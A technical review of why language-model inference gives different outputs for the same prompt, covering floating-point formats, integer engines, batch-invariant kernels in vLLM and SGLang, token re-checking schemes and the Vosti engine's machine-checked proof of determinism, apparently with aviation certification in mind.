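The remedy from Yuan and colleagues, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than running entirely in FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. However, it is slow because FP32 calculations cannot use the GPU's special units for 16-bit matrix products. Zhu and colleagues measured the time per output token at 4.2 to 13.1 times that of BF16, depending on the model and GPU.

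Their own method, HEAL, gets most of the benefit while still using the fast 16-bit units. It splits each activation (an intermediate value in the network) into an FP16 number and a second FP16 number that holds what the first rounding lost. It multiplies both by the weights and adds the results. For attention, it stores queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers with shared scale factors, so the KV cache doesn't grow.

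Zhu and colleagues tested HEAL on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using two NVIDIA GPUs and one from AMD. They counted how often the final answer differed from an FP32 reference run's. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 8.03% in BF16, 3.84% in FP16, 0.07% with HEAL and 0.01% in FP32. On an H100, HEAL raised the time per token from 41.7 to 91.7 milliseconds, compared with 546.5 for FP32.

HEAL is designed to preserve the final answer, though the wording may differ. That would suit an application that picks from a fixed list, but the rate of seven changed answers in 10,000 was measured on one set of questions and is not a proven bound. The method also depends on activations staying within FP16's range. The largest value seen in testing was below 1,024, far below the limit of 65,504, and HEAL can rescale channels known to produce extreme values, but neither fact rules out an overflow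 on an untested prompt.

Du and colleagues ran each model on one GPU, first in BF16 and then in FP16. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the bit. Switching formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet 19 of its answers changed between right and wrong. An applicant who compared only the overall scores would have missed these changes.

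Their remedy recomputes the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits are within 0.001 of each other. On an A10G GPU, it raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models that improved most. These included TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model whose agreement on the mathematics problems rose from 41% to 63%. The remedy added less than 4% to latency. It had no effect at a batch size of 8, and almost none when every linear layer ran in an 8-bit floating-point format.

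Du and colleagues attribute most of the divergence they could correct to the output layer, and found that extending FP32 to one more layer made agreement worse. Zhu and colleagues found that they had to correct most of the network. These results conflict less than they seem to, because correcting the output layer takes little computation but much of the error comes from earlier layers. In the first study, running every layer in FP32 raised TinyLlama's agreement to 88%, compared with 63% from correcting the output layer alone. In 29 of the 59 TinyLlama outputs that diverged, the gap at the first difference was above the threshold, so the remedy would not have been triggered there.

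### Integer arithmetic

Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of the terms does not affect the result. Karim built an inference engine, tritify, on this principle. It converts the weights once to integers between −265,720 and 265,720, each standing for a multiple of a stored scale factor. At run time it converts the activations in the same way, multiplies them by the weights, and adds the products in a 64-bit total. The total cannot overflow with fewer than about 130 million terms, even if every product is as large as possible. The engine then rescales the result using a fixed rounding rule. It computes square roots with an integer algorithm and looks up exponentials in a precomputed table.

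Karim notes that a design that avoids floating-point numbers must still fix the width of every integer, the rounding rule, the behaviour on overflow and the order in which operations run. With all of these fixed, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced byte-identical logits on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion parameters, gave the same results when split across three machines as on one.

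With this method, GLM-4.5-Air takes up 427 GB, about twice its size in BF16. After optimisation, a forward pass over 512 tokens of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model still took 11.4 seconds on a CPU. Karim demonstrated identical results on a GPU only for a single matrix product.

The guarantee also holds only for a fixed input and schedule. The engine scales each block of activations by the largest value in it. If a shared server processed two requests in one block, a large value in one request would change how the other was rounded, even though every sum was exact.

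Hardware can follow the same principle. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes an 8-bit integer inference chip whose specification defines every operation down to the bit. A software model can therefore predict the chip's output exactly, which the designers checked byte by byte on t5-small, a small translation model. A certifier could use such a software model to compute the expected result that each test case needs.

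Converting from BF16 to 8-bit integers is much coarser than the conversion in tritify. If the largest weight in a group is 1.27, an 8-bit code has steps of 0.01, so a weight of 0.004 becomes zero. In *Towards Fully 8-bit Integer Inference for the Transformer Model*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) ran translation and language models almost entirely in 8-bit integers, with results comparable to floating point and nearly four times less memory, but they had to modify the transformer's architecture.

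This conversion to coarser numbers, called quantisation, changes the function the model computes. The error differs from rounding during inference because more precise arithmetic afterwards cannot recover the original weights. Even switching between 16-bit formats can change outputs. Du and colleagues had stored TinyLlama's weights in BF16 for one run and FP16 for the other, which is why 12% of outputs still differed with every layer in FP32. Karim's much finer conversion still changed the top token at 3 of 512 positions, all near-ties.

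An applicant could test the original model and then show that quantisation does not degrade it, as EASA's guidance calls for with any such transformation. Alternatively, the applicant could quantise first and submit the integer model for certification, which means repeating every accuracy and robustness test on it. The integer model is simpler for a certifier to examine. If the schedule were also fixed, near-ties would still occur, but every machine would resolve them the same way.

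## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the language model Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, the most common text appeared in only 78 runs.

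Both birthplaces are correct, but the variation can also change an answer from right to wrong. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Both models ran with greedy decoding and SGLang's standard settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of the answer changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Whether a model passes a test can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

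### Thread timing and batch size

The usual explanation is parallel hardware. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run, which can change the rounded total. This operation, called an atomic add, guarantees that every contribution is counted but does not guarantee the order.

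Thinking Machines rejected this explanation for the forward pass. On a GPU, they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. Kernels for the forward pass rarely use atomic adds, because there are usually enough separate sums to give each of the GPU's cores its own. When several cores do share a sum, each stores a partial result, and a final step adds these in a fixed order.

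Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a version of Qwen3-8B with integer weights gave repeatable results with one of vLLM's kernels for compressed weights. With that kernel switched off, vLLM fell back on another that uses atomic adds, and repeated runs diverged. A reviewer would have to check which kernel a given configuration calls.

When the same prompt gives different outputs, the usual cause is a change in batch size. A kernel gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, but the order in which it adds numbers depends on the size of the whole batch. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million, though each result was repeatable. On a server, the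 batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which users can't see or control.

Only the size of the batch seems to affect a request's output. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests in the batch never changed the result. An investigator who had logged the batch size and chunk boundaries at every step could therefore replay a request exactly on the same configuration, even without special kernels.

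### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines' remedy was to make every kernel batch-invariant. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, define the property formally. Let $F_n(X)_i$ be a kernel's output for the $i$-th request in a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if, for any two batches $X$ and $X'$ of any sizes $n$ and $m$,

$$x_i = x'_j \implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

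with equality to the bit. Operations that treat each number separately normally have this property already. That leaves normalisation, matrix products and attention, which all add up many numbers.

RMSNorm computes the sum of the squares in each row. The standard kernel gives each row to one core unless there are fewer rows than cores. In that case, it splits each row among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never splits a row. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

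For a matrix product, the kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, in tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, while an H100 GPU has up to 132 cores. To use the idle cores, standard libraries apply "split-K", which divides each dot product among several cores and combines the parts. They may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small batches, which adds numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile configuration for every batch size and no split-K. Thinking Machines measured about 20% lower performance than with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a much larger loss with the same kernels. On a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, the peak rate fell from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second.

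Attention is harder, because the number of keys grows with the text and the engine may process the same token in prefill or in decode. Suppose a decode step covers 1,000 keys. There is only one query per request, so the kernel divides the keys among cores to use more of the GPU. It would normally choose enough equal splits to fill the available cores, so with four splits, each would have 250 keys.

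The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split and lets the number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000th token's 1,000 keys always form three splits of 256 and one of 232, in both prefill and decode. Always using four equal splits would not keep the grouping the same. In decode, the token would add its keys in four groups of 250. If the engine computed the same token while prefilling a 1,200-token prompt, the splits would end at keys 300, 600, 900 and 1,200. The token cannot use later keys, so it would add its own in groups of 300, 300, 300 and 100.

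The boundary between cached and new keys can also change the output. Suppose the kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, with 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. Handled separately, the cached keys take up three blocks and the new ones two, but all 128 together fill exactly four. Thinking Machines' version writes the new keys into the cache before attention starts, so the grouping is always the same.

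LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's developers also had to change chunked prefill. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive and the engine can process 8,192 tokens per step. It would normally process the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where one user's prompt was cut would depend on the length of the other's. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the split size, which is 2,048 in this example.

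With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### What the deterministic modes cost

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each, using Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is still 62% more time than standard vLLM, or 38% less throughput.

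Later papers confuse extra time with loss of throughput. LMSYS compares a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines with an average of 34.35% for SGLang, both measured as extra time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) repeats the 61.5% as a loss of throughput. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20%, which is Thinking Machines' figure for the matrix products alone.

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source engines, now have deterministic modes. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta and runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. The page lists the models that the developers have validated, so users would have to test any others. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode supports chips from the same three makers and Huawei's Ascend processors. Prefix reuse works with most of its attention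 kernels but not with FlashInfer, a widely used kernel set. Qin and colleagues still found mismatched logits in both modes on some models, which the next section discusses.

Neither engine's documentation gives a cost, and outside measurements differ widely.

| Measured by | Engine | Model | Time compared with standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | vLLM prototype | Qwen3-8B | 1.62 times |
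| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 to 1.56 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM | Three large models | Up to 3.8 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 to 6.34 times per output token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | 2.83 to 10.3 times per output token |

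Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported throughput, converted here to time. Xin and colleagues measured latency under several kinds of traffic, and their highest ratios probably come largely from queueing, because a slow server falls behind at request rates that a faster one can handle. They found that a single decode step took 1.36 to 2.00 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its standard mode. Zhao and colleagues timed a decode step for 32 requests in vLLM at 19.4 milliseconds in standard mode and 88.4 in deterministic mode, with matrix products causing most of the increase. All three groups were presenting faster alternatives of their own, but an estimated slowdown of 20% or 30% is still clearly too optimistic for vLLM's current mode.

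Much of this slowdown looks avoidable. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once chosen, and that the batch affects the result only because the engine uses batch size to choose among them. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices before the server starts. With choices tuned to the traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines. Settings tuned for one kind of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long on another kind as settings tuned for that kind.

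DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference of its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels for decoding, one that keeps each sequence on a single core and one that spreads it over several cores but adds in the same order. The report calls the overhead minimal but gives no number.

Another approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, prefills each prompt alone and pads every decode step to the same size with dummy tokens. At a size of 256, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's deterministic mode. But padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode once the padded size exceeded 64. *BlockLock* (2026) reports 5.4% to 6.9% more latency than standard vLLM with a fixed batch of four.

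Most of these performance losses come from sharing a GPU among many users. An onboard aircraft system serving one crew could run each request alone, with fixed chunk sizes, and would lose little performance.

### Checking tokens afterwards

Gond and colleagues object that with batch-invariant kernels, a single request that needs repeatable output slows down the rest of its batch, because all the requests go through the same kernels. In their test, SGLang generated 845 tokens per second in total for ten ordinary requests and 931 with an eleventh, but only 415 when the eleventh required determinism. They used an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues measured the mode running 1.76 times as fast on a 2026 version of SGLang, so the drop would probably be smaller now.

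Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on two observations. First, changing the batch size rarely changes the next token if the text so far is the same. Second, most standard kernels are position-invariant, though not batch-invariant, so a request gets the same result at any position in a batch of a given size. LLM-42 therefore decodes with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks the tokens in a separate, fixed-size forward pass.

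Suppose the checking window is four tokens long. Prefill, which LLM-42 runs without mixing in other requests, produces a reliable token A. Fast decoding then adds B, C and D. The checking pass processes all four tokens together and computes which token should follow each of them. If it also gets B, C and D, the engine releases all three, plus the token that follows D. If it gets B and then X instead of C, the engine releases B and X, discards C and D, and resumes from X. In both cases, the engine replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, because fast decoding may have left slightly different numbers in the cache even for correct tokens.

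In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, 2% less than without determinism. With all requests deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other. It recomputed at most 11% of tokens in those workloads. A larger window reduces the work of checking each token but means recomputing more tokens after a mismatch. In a live-traffic test, the recomputed share rose from 7% with a window of 32 tokens to 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests in one pass.

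Other groups got less favourable results with LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues found that it had to discard 18% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When every request needed determinism, it was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer SGLang and compared it with Detent under live traffic. Even when 2% of requests were deterministic, LLM-42's median latency was 15% to 20% higher than that of Detent, which made every request deterministic. LLM-42 did have slightly higher throughput on long documents when at most 20% of requests needed determinism.

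The rollbacks also make timing harder to certify. Each checking pass yields at least one new token, so the engine always makes progress, but a worst-case bound has to allow for a mismatch at the start of every window. With 64-token windows, that would mean 63 decode steps and a checking pass for each token released. Gond and colleagues never saw this happen, but they did not rule it out.

### What still varies

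All these methods guarantee identical output only within one configuration. Cankaya tested which settings a configuration has to include and got bit-identical results after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and its kernel, the batch size and the number of GPUs sharing each layer. Two A100s from different cloud providers produced identical results, so replacing a failed card with another of the same model should be safe. Switching to a different GPU model may change the output, because the way the matrix units group additions is fixed in hardware and differs between generations. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the network's internal vectors by 1% to 5%, while a minor update left the A100's results unchanged.

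Large models run on several GPUs, which each compute part of a sum and then combine their results. With four GPUs, the order of addition can change the rounded result, although with two it can't, since $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same number. Some standard methods use a different order for different parts of the data. vLLM's deterministic mode now adds the contributions in a fixed order, but according to its documentation this does not yet work for data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. Moving from four GPUs to eight divides the sums differently and can also change the output, unless the kernels are designed to prevent it.

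Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. If the router, which chooses the blocks of weights for each token, gives two blocks nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different block. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explains the 45% discard rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Batch-invariant kernels prevent the problem within one configuration by giving the router identical numbers, but a new GPU or library can bring it back.

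Xin and colleagues warn that some 8-bit floating-point serving systems share scale factors across a batch, so the output for a prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. Karim's integer engine has the same weakness. Using a separate scale for each token, or one fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

Seeded sampling needs a separate check. Xin and colleagues found that seeded output in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 test cases where one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p.

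A customer of a hosted model can't control any of these things. The provider chooses the GPUs, the engine and its version, and, as Hatta points out, can also change the model itself. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atıl and colleagues, in which task scores differed by up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes of repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings.

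## A machine-checked proof that an inference engine is deterministic

The evidence that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang work comes from tests in which their developers run prompts under different loads and check that the outputs match. These tests can't rule out mismatches in cases the developers did not try. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues at Duke University released Vosti, an inference engine they proved to be deterministic, with a computer checking most of the proof. Before building it, they tested how well the existing modes work.

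### Tests of vLLM and SGLang

The tests varied four aspects of how an engine processes a request:

- Batch make-up: 32 prompts of 17 to 8,193 tokens ran alone and in batches of 2, 4 and 8, in different orders (296 comparisons).
- Prompt chunking: 18 prompts of up to 32,768 tokens ran in chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens and in one piece (90 comparisons).
- Prefill against decode: the engine generated a response one token at a time. A second engine then received the prompt plus part of that response as a single prompt, and had to give the same logits for the next token (384 comparisons).
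- Prefix reuse: a prompt ran with an empty cache, and again after another request had filled the cache (14 comparisons).

Each comparison covered the full vector of logits, so it caught differences too small to change a token. All runs used BF16 on one H200 GPU. Qin and colleagues tested each deterministic mode with attention kernels from the FlashAttention 3 library (FA3) and with kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs.

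On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching results in all 784 comparisons with either set of kernels, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with FA3. With Triton, SGLang's results matched in every batch and chunking test and in 13 of the 14 prefix-reuse comparisons, but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons of prefill with decode.

On Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations had mismatches in every category. The table gives the number of matching comparisons.

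| Engine and mode | Attention kernels | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Prefix (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | FA3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
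| Vosti | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

An engine normally prefills the prompt and decodes the answer. But if it runs short of memory, it may evict a half-finished request from the cache and later recompute it, prefilling the tokens it has already generated along with the prompt. If prefill and decode give different results for the same tokens, the rest of the answer could depend on how full the memory was.

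The developers' own tests would have missed much of this. LMSYS ran 50 trials per test on Qwen3-8B and got up to 18 different outputs in standard mode, but always one in deterministic mode. None of those tests compared prefill with decode, and prefix reuse was switched off for the Triton kernels. Xin and colleagues found that both engines' deterministic modes passed every applicable test on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, including tests of prefix reuse. These runs used FA3, and neither model has the feature that causes problems in Gemma3-4B.

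### Where the mismatches come from

That feature is sliding-window attention. In some layers of Gemma3-4B, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. In both engines, FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to mask tokens outside the window, and the result also affects how it divides up the work. One long request can therefore change the order of addition for a short one. SGLang has a related problem in decode, where the width of the table that locates cache pages affects which kernel is chosen, even if the keys are the same.

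SGLang's Triton kernels use different numerical algorithms for prefill and decode, which is why they almost never agree on either model.

In vLLM's Triton kernels, the cause is the way attention tracks the maximum score. An attention kernel works through the keys in tiles and keeps the highest score so far, which it subtracts from each score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow. This maximum starts at minus infinity, but if the attention window excludes the whole first tile for a token, the kernel can replace it with 0. Suppose the token's real scores are −3 and −5. The maximum then stays at 0 instead of becoming −3, which would give the same final weights in exact arithmetic but changes how they round. Whether the kernel visits the excluded tile depends on which other tokens it processes in the same group. With full attention, every token attends to the first key, so the first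 tile is never completely excluded. This probably explains why the same kernels passed on Llama3.1-8B.

Qin and colleagues traced only some of the mismatches, and they don't call all of them bugs. They think the results mainly show the limits of batch invariance, because a batch-invariant kernel can still give different results in prefill and decode. This is a fair reading of vLLM's mismatches from chunking and between prefill and decode, since its documentation guarantees only that outputs don't depend on batch size or request order. The documentation's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, and the developers excluded the test of decode against prefill for one model with sliding windows. However, the mode is meant to prevent the 54 to 103 batch mismatches. SGLang's mismatches are harder to excuse, because its documentation calls the mode "fully deterministic" and lists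 chunked prefill and prefix reuse as compatible with the Triton kernels.

A model with sliding-window attention can still produce repeatable output. *BlockLock* reports complete agreement for Gemma3-4B on two GPUs when the batch size and padded lengths stay fixed, compared with 21.8% agreement for ordinary padded batches of eight. The tests changed only the other requests in the batch.

### The definition

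Earlier guarantees of determinism listed the conditions that could vary without changing the output. Zhao and colleagues promise that their system, CoRun, produces the same tokens regardless of the other requests, a request's position in the batch or the order of arrival. Qin and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover chunking, caching and any later optimisation, so they defined determinism only in terms of input and output.

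Let $W$ be the configuration, meaning the weights and the full hardware and software setup. At each step, the engine emits a record $(\ell, y)$ for some of its requests, where $\ell$ is the bit pattern of the logits and $y$ is the chosen token. For a run $T$ and a request $r$, let $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ be the list of $r$'s records in order. It leaves out other requests' records, batch positions and the steps at which $r$ produced nothing. The engine is deterministic if, for any two finite runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ under the same $W$, and any requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ newly admitted in them with the same prompt and initial sampler state,

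$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

Here $\preceq$ means "is a prefix of". Suppose an idle server has produced 200 tokens and a busy one 40 for the same prompt. The busy server's 40 records must be identical to the idle server's first 40, down to the last bit of every logit. Either run may start with other requests in progress and any cache contents that normal operation could have left.

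### The proof for the engine

Vosti's engine is a Rust program modelled on vLLM, with continuous batching, chunked prefill and a paged cache that requests can share. Its developers wrote the proof in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. They state what each function requires and guarantees, then add the intermediate steps of the argument. Verus rejects the program if any step doesn't follow.

This part of the proof ignores arithmetic. It treats each kernel as an unknown function from one request's input to that request's output. A separate proof must show that the kernel's result for a request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Let $\mathrm{Forward}(W, h)$ be the logits that the model would give for a token history $h$ if it started with an empty cache. The goal is to show that every vector of logits the engine emits for a request equals $\mathrm{Forward}(W, h)$, where $h$ is that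 request's history.

The cache is the main obstacle, because its contents depend on everything the server has done before. The proof therefore maintains an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every step. For each token sequence $q$ in the cache and each position $p$ in it,

$$\mathrm{kv}[q.\mathrm{slots}[p]] = f_{\mathrm{KV}}(W,\, q.\mathrm{tokens},\, p)$$

The left side is the token's keys and values in every layer, as stored in the memory slot for position $p$. The right side is what a fresh computation on the tokens up to and including $p$ would give. Every stored entry matches its recomputed value bit for bit.

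Suppose each page of the cache holds two tokens. Request A is "climb to flight level" and request B is "climb to three thousand". Both use page 7 for "climb to". A's last two tokens are on page 2 and B's are on page 9. After both requests finish, the engine keeps the pages in case they are useful again.

When memory runs short, the engine may evict page 2, because no other page continues from it. This can't break the invariant, since it only removes an entry. The engine must not evict page 7 while page 9 continues from it. Otherwise, it might refill page 7 with "descend to", and a new request for "descend to three thousand" could then reuse page 9, whose values the model had computed after "climb to".

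Now request C arrives, again with "climb to flight level". The engine attaches page 7, recomputes "flight level" and writes the result to a free page, say page 4. By the invariant, page 7 holds exactly what a fresh computation would have produced. The recomputation therefore starts from the right values and writes the right values to page 4, so the invariant still holds.

This argument depends on several rules in the code. Vosti uses hashes to find candidate pages but compares the actual tokens, the depth in the sequence and the preceding page, so a hash collision can't cause a false match. Shared pages are read-only, and each request writes new values to its own slots. In each step, the engine looks up reusable pages before it registers the ones it is about to compute, so no request can read a page that is still empty. Looser matching can let an attacker's context influence another user's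 request through the cached values. Qin and colleagues cite HijackKV, an attack of this kind on engines that reuse cached text regardless of what came before it.

When the engine starts, the cache is empty, so the invariant holds trivially. Verus checks that each step from a state $E$ to a state $E'$ preserves it:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(E, W) \,\wedge\, E \to E' \;\implies\; \mathrm{Inv}(E', W) \,\wedge\, \ell_u = \mathrm{Forward}(W, h_u)$$

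where the last equation holds for every request $u$ that produces output in the step. By induction, it holds at every step of every run.

Determinism follows from a second induction, over the outputs of one request. Two requests with the same prompt start with the same history, so their first logits are equal. The sampler is a fixed function of the logits and its own state, so it returns the same token and next state for both. The histories therefore stay equal, and the same argument applies to the next token.

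Zhao and colleagues prove their guarantee for CoRun by a similar induction over tokens, but on paper. Their proof covers the design, so a mistake in the code could still break the guarantee. Verus checks the engine code that runs.

### The proof for the kernels

For each kernel, a second tool written for Vosti compares two runs of the same code. For a matrix product, one run has $M$ input rows, each belonging to a token from any request, and the other has a single input row. The tool has to show that if row $x$ of the large run has the same bits as the single row, and the weights are the same, then the two corresponding output rows have the same bits. The other input rows of the large run can contain anything.

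The kernel divides the output into tiles and computes each one separately. Suppose a tile has 16 rows and $x = 37$. Counting from zero, row 37 is row 5 of tile 2, while the single row is row 0 of tile 0. The tool pairs these two tile computations and goes through them operation by operation:

1. Both start with a running total of zero.
2. Both loop over the same number of pieces of the dot product, in the same order. The number depends on the length of the dot product and the size of the pieces, and neither changes with $M$.
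3. In each pass, both load one piece of the row and the matching tile of weights, multiply them and add the result to the running total.
4. Both store the final total.

The tool then works backwards from the output to find the inputs it depends on. Row 5 of the result depends on row 5 of the activations, the tile of weights and row 5 of the previous total, and on nothing from the other 15 rows. The totals start equal and each pass adds equal amounts in the same way, so they end equal.

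Z3, an automatic solver, checks the side conditions. These are mostly facts about whole numbers, for example that row 37 belongs to tile 2, that the loops have equal length and that the stores cover the whole output row. There is no need to model how the chip rounds, because two computations that apply the same operations in the same order to the same inputs produce identical rounding errors.

Attention is harder because the same token can be in a different row in prefill than in decode, and can need a different number of loop passes. If the engine prefills six tokens at once, the fourth token is the fourth of six queries, but in decode it is the only query. The tool matches the two queries by their position in the text. The prefill loop can also be longer, because the kernel may visit later tiles of keys that are masked for the fourth token.

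If a tile contains no visible key for a token, Vosti's kernel explicitly leaves that token's running maximum and totals unchanged. The tool proves that such a pass changes nothing, so it can skip the pass when pairing the two loops. This rule also avoids the problem in vLLM's Triton kernels, where a hidden tile could change the maximum.

When a tile is only partly hidden, the tool tracks which scores the mask sets to minus infinity and infers that the corresponding weights are zero. The values at those positions then don't affect the result, provided they are finite. An infinite value there could make the sum undefined, because zero times infinity is undefined.

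### Effort and speed

| Component | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 14,043 | 876 | 64,952 | 53 seconds, using 127 parallel workers |
| Kernels | 3,028 | 500 | 0 | 17 seconds per configuration, on one core |
| Kernel-checking tool | 17,182 | 0 | 0 | Not verified |

The engine needed about 4.6 lines of proof per line of code, but a reviewer would not have to read the whole proof because Verus checks it. The specification uses 168 lines to define determinism and its supporting notions. The other 708 lines state assumptions about the kernels and other operations outside the engine, and a reviewer should read those closely. Checking the proof takes about a minute, so developers could repeat it after every change to the code.

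Vosti also passed all its tests. Seven Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, matched in all 5,488 comparisons (784 each).

With four requests at a time, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but processed prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. Qin and colleagues attribute this partly to tile sizes, since Vosti's small tiles suit token generation and vLLM's larger ones suit prompt processing. They also simulated four sessions with a coding agent, each with a 16,000-token prompt and six replies of 768 tokens. Vosti was 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' standard modes. Vosti spent more than 90% of its time in this test generating tokens, which is its relative strength, so it would probably compare less well on work with long documents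 and short answers.

Part of the slowdown comes from fixing one kernel configuration for each operation. An engine could run faster by switching between kernels if they were known to give the same bits. Xin and colleagues argue that only measurement can show whether they do. In their tests, 18 configurations of one kernel all agreed, while two tile widths of another gave different results for 31 of 32 tokens. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, instead offer a checker that compares the compiled code of two kernels without running them. They designed it to be sound, so it should never declare two kernels equivalent when they aren't, though it misses some equivalent pairs. They also rebuilt matrix products from NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library in Triton, with identical bits on three GPU models. Vosti can't verify closed kernels, so open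 copies like these might eventually let it use faster kernels.

### What the proof takes on trust

The proof has a substantial trusted base:

- The Triton compiler and the GPU. The kernel proof is about Triton source code. It assumes, for example, that the compiled matrix operation treats row 5 of a tile exactly as it would treat row 0, whatever the other rows contain. Tests support this on the configurations that Qin and colleagues tried.
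- The kernel-checking tool. It translates Triton into a simpler form, applies its own rules and passes questions to Z3. It is slightly longer than the engine and kernels combined, and nobody has verified it.
- The link between the two proofs. Verus takes the kernel guarantees as given, in a version translated into its own language. If the translation promised slightly more than the tool had proved, neither checker would notice.
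- Finite values. The attention proof assumes that there are no infinities or undefined numbers among the values it loads, and Vosti doesn't check this while running. A certifier could ask for a runtime check, or for a proved limit on the values.

Work on verified compilers could eventually shrink the first item. Yang and colleagues' checker already works closer to the hardware, on the assembly code that the Triton compiler produces, but it can't cover the last stage either. They warn that NVIDIA's assembler may reorder additions. Sometimes the graphics driver does this final translation when the program loads, so an applicant would have to freeze the driver too, because updating it can change the results of an unchanged program.

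### What remains unproved

A deterministic engine can still compute the wrong logits, as one that always returns zeros does. Qin and colleagues did not verify the model's arithmetic against a reference, so an applicant would need separate evidence that the engine computes the function the developers trained.

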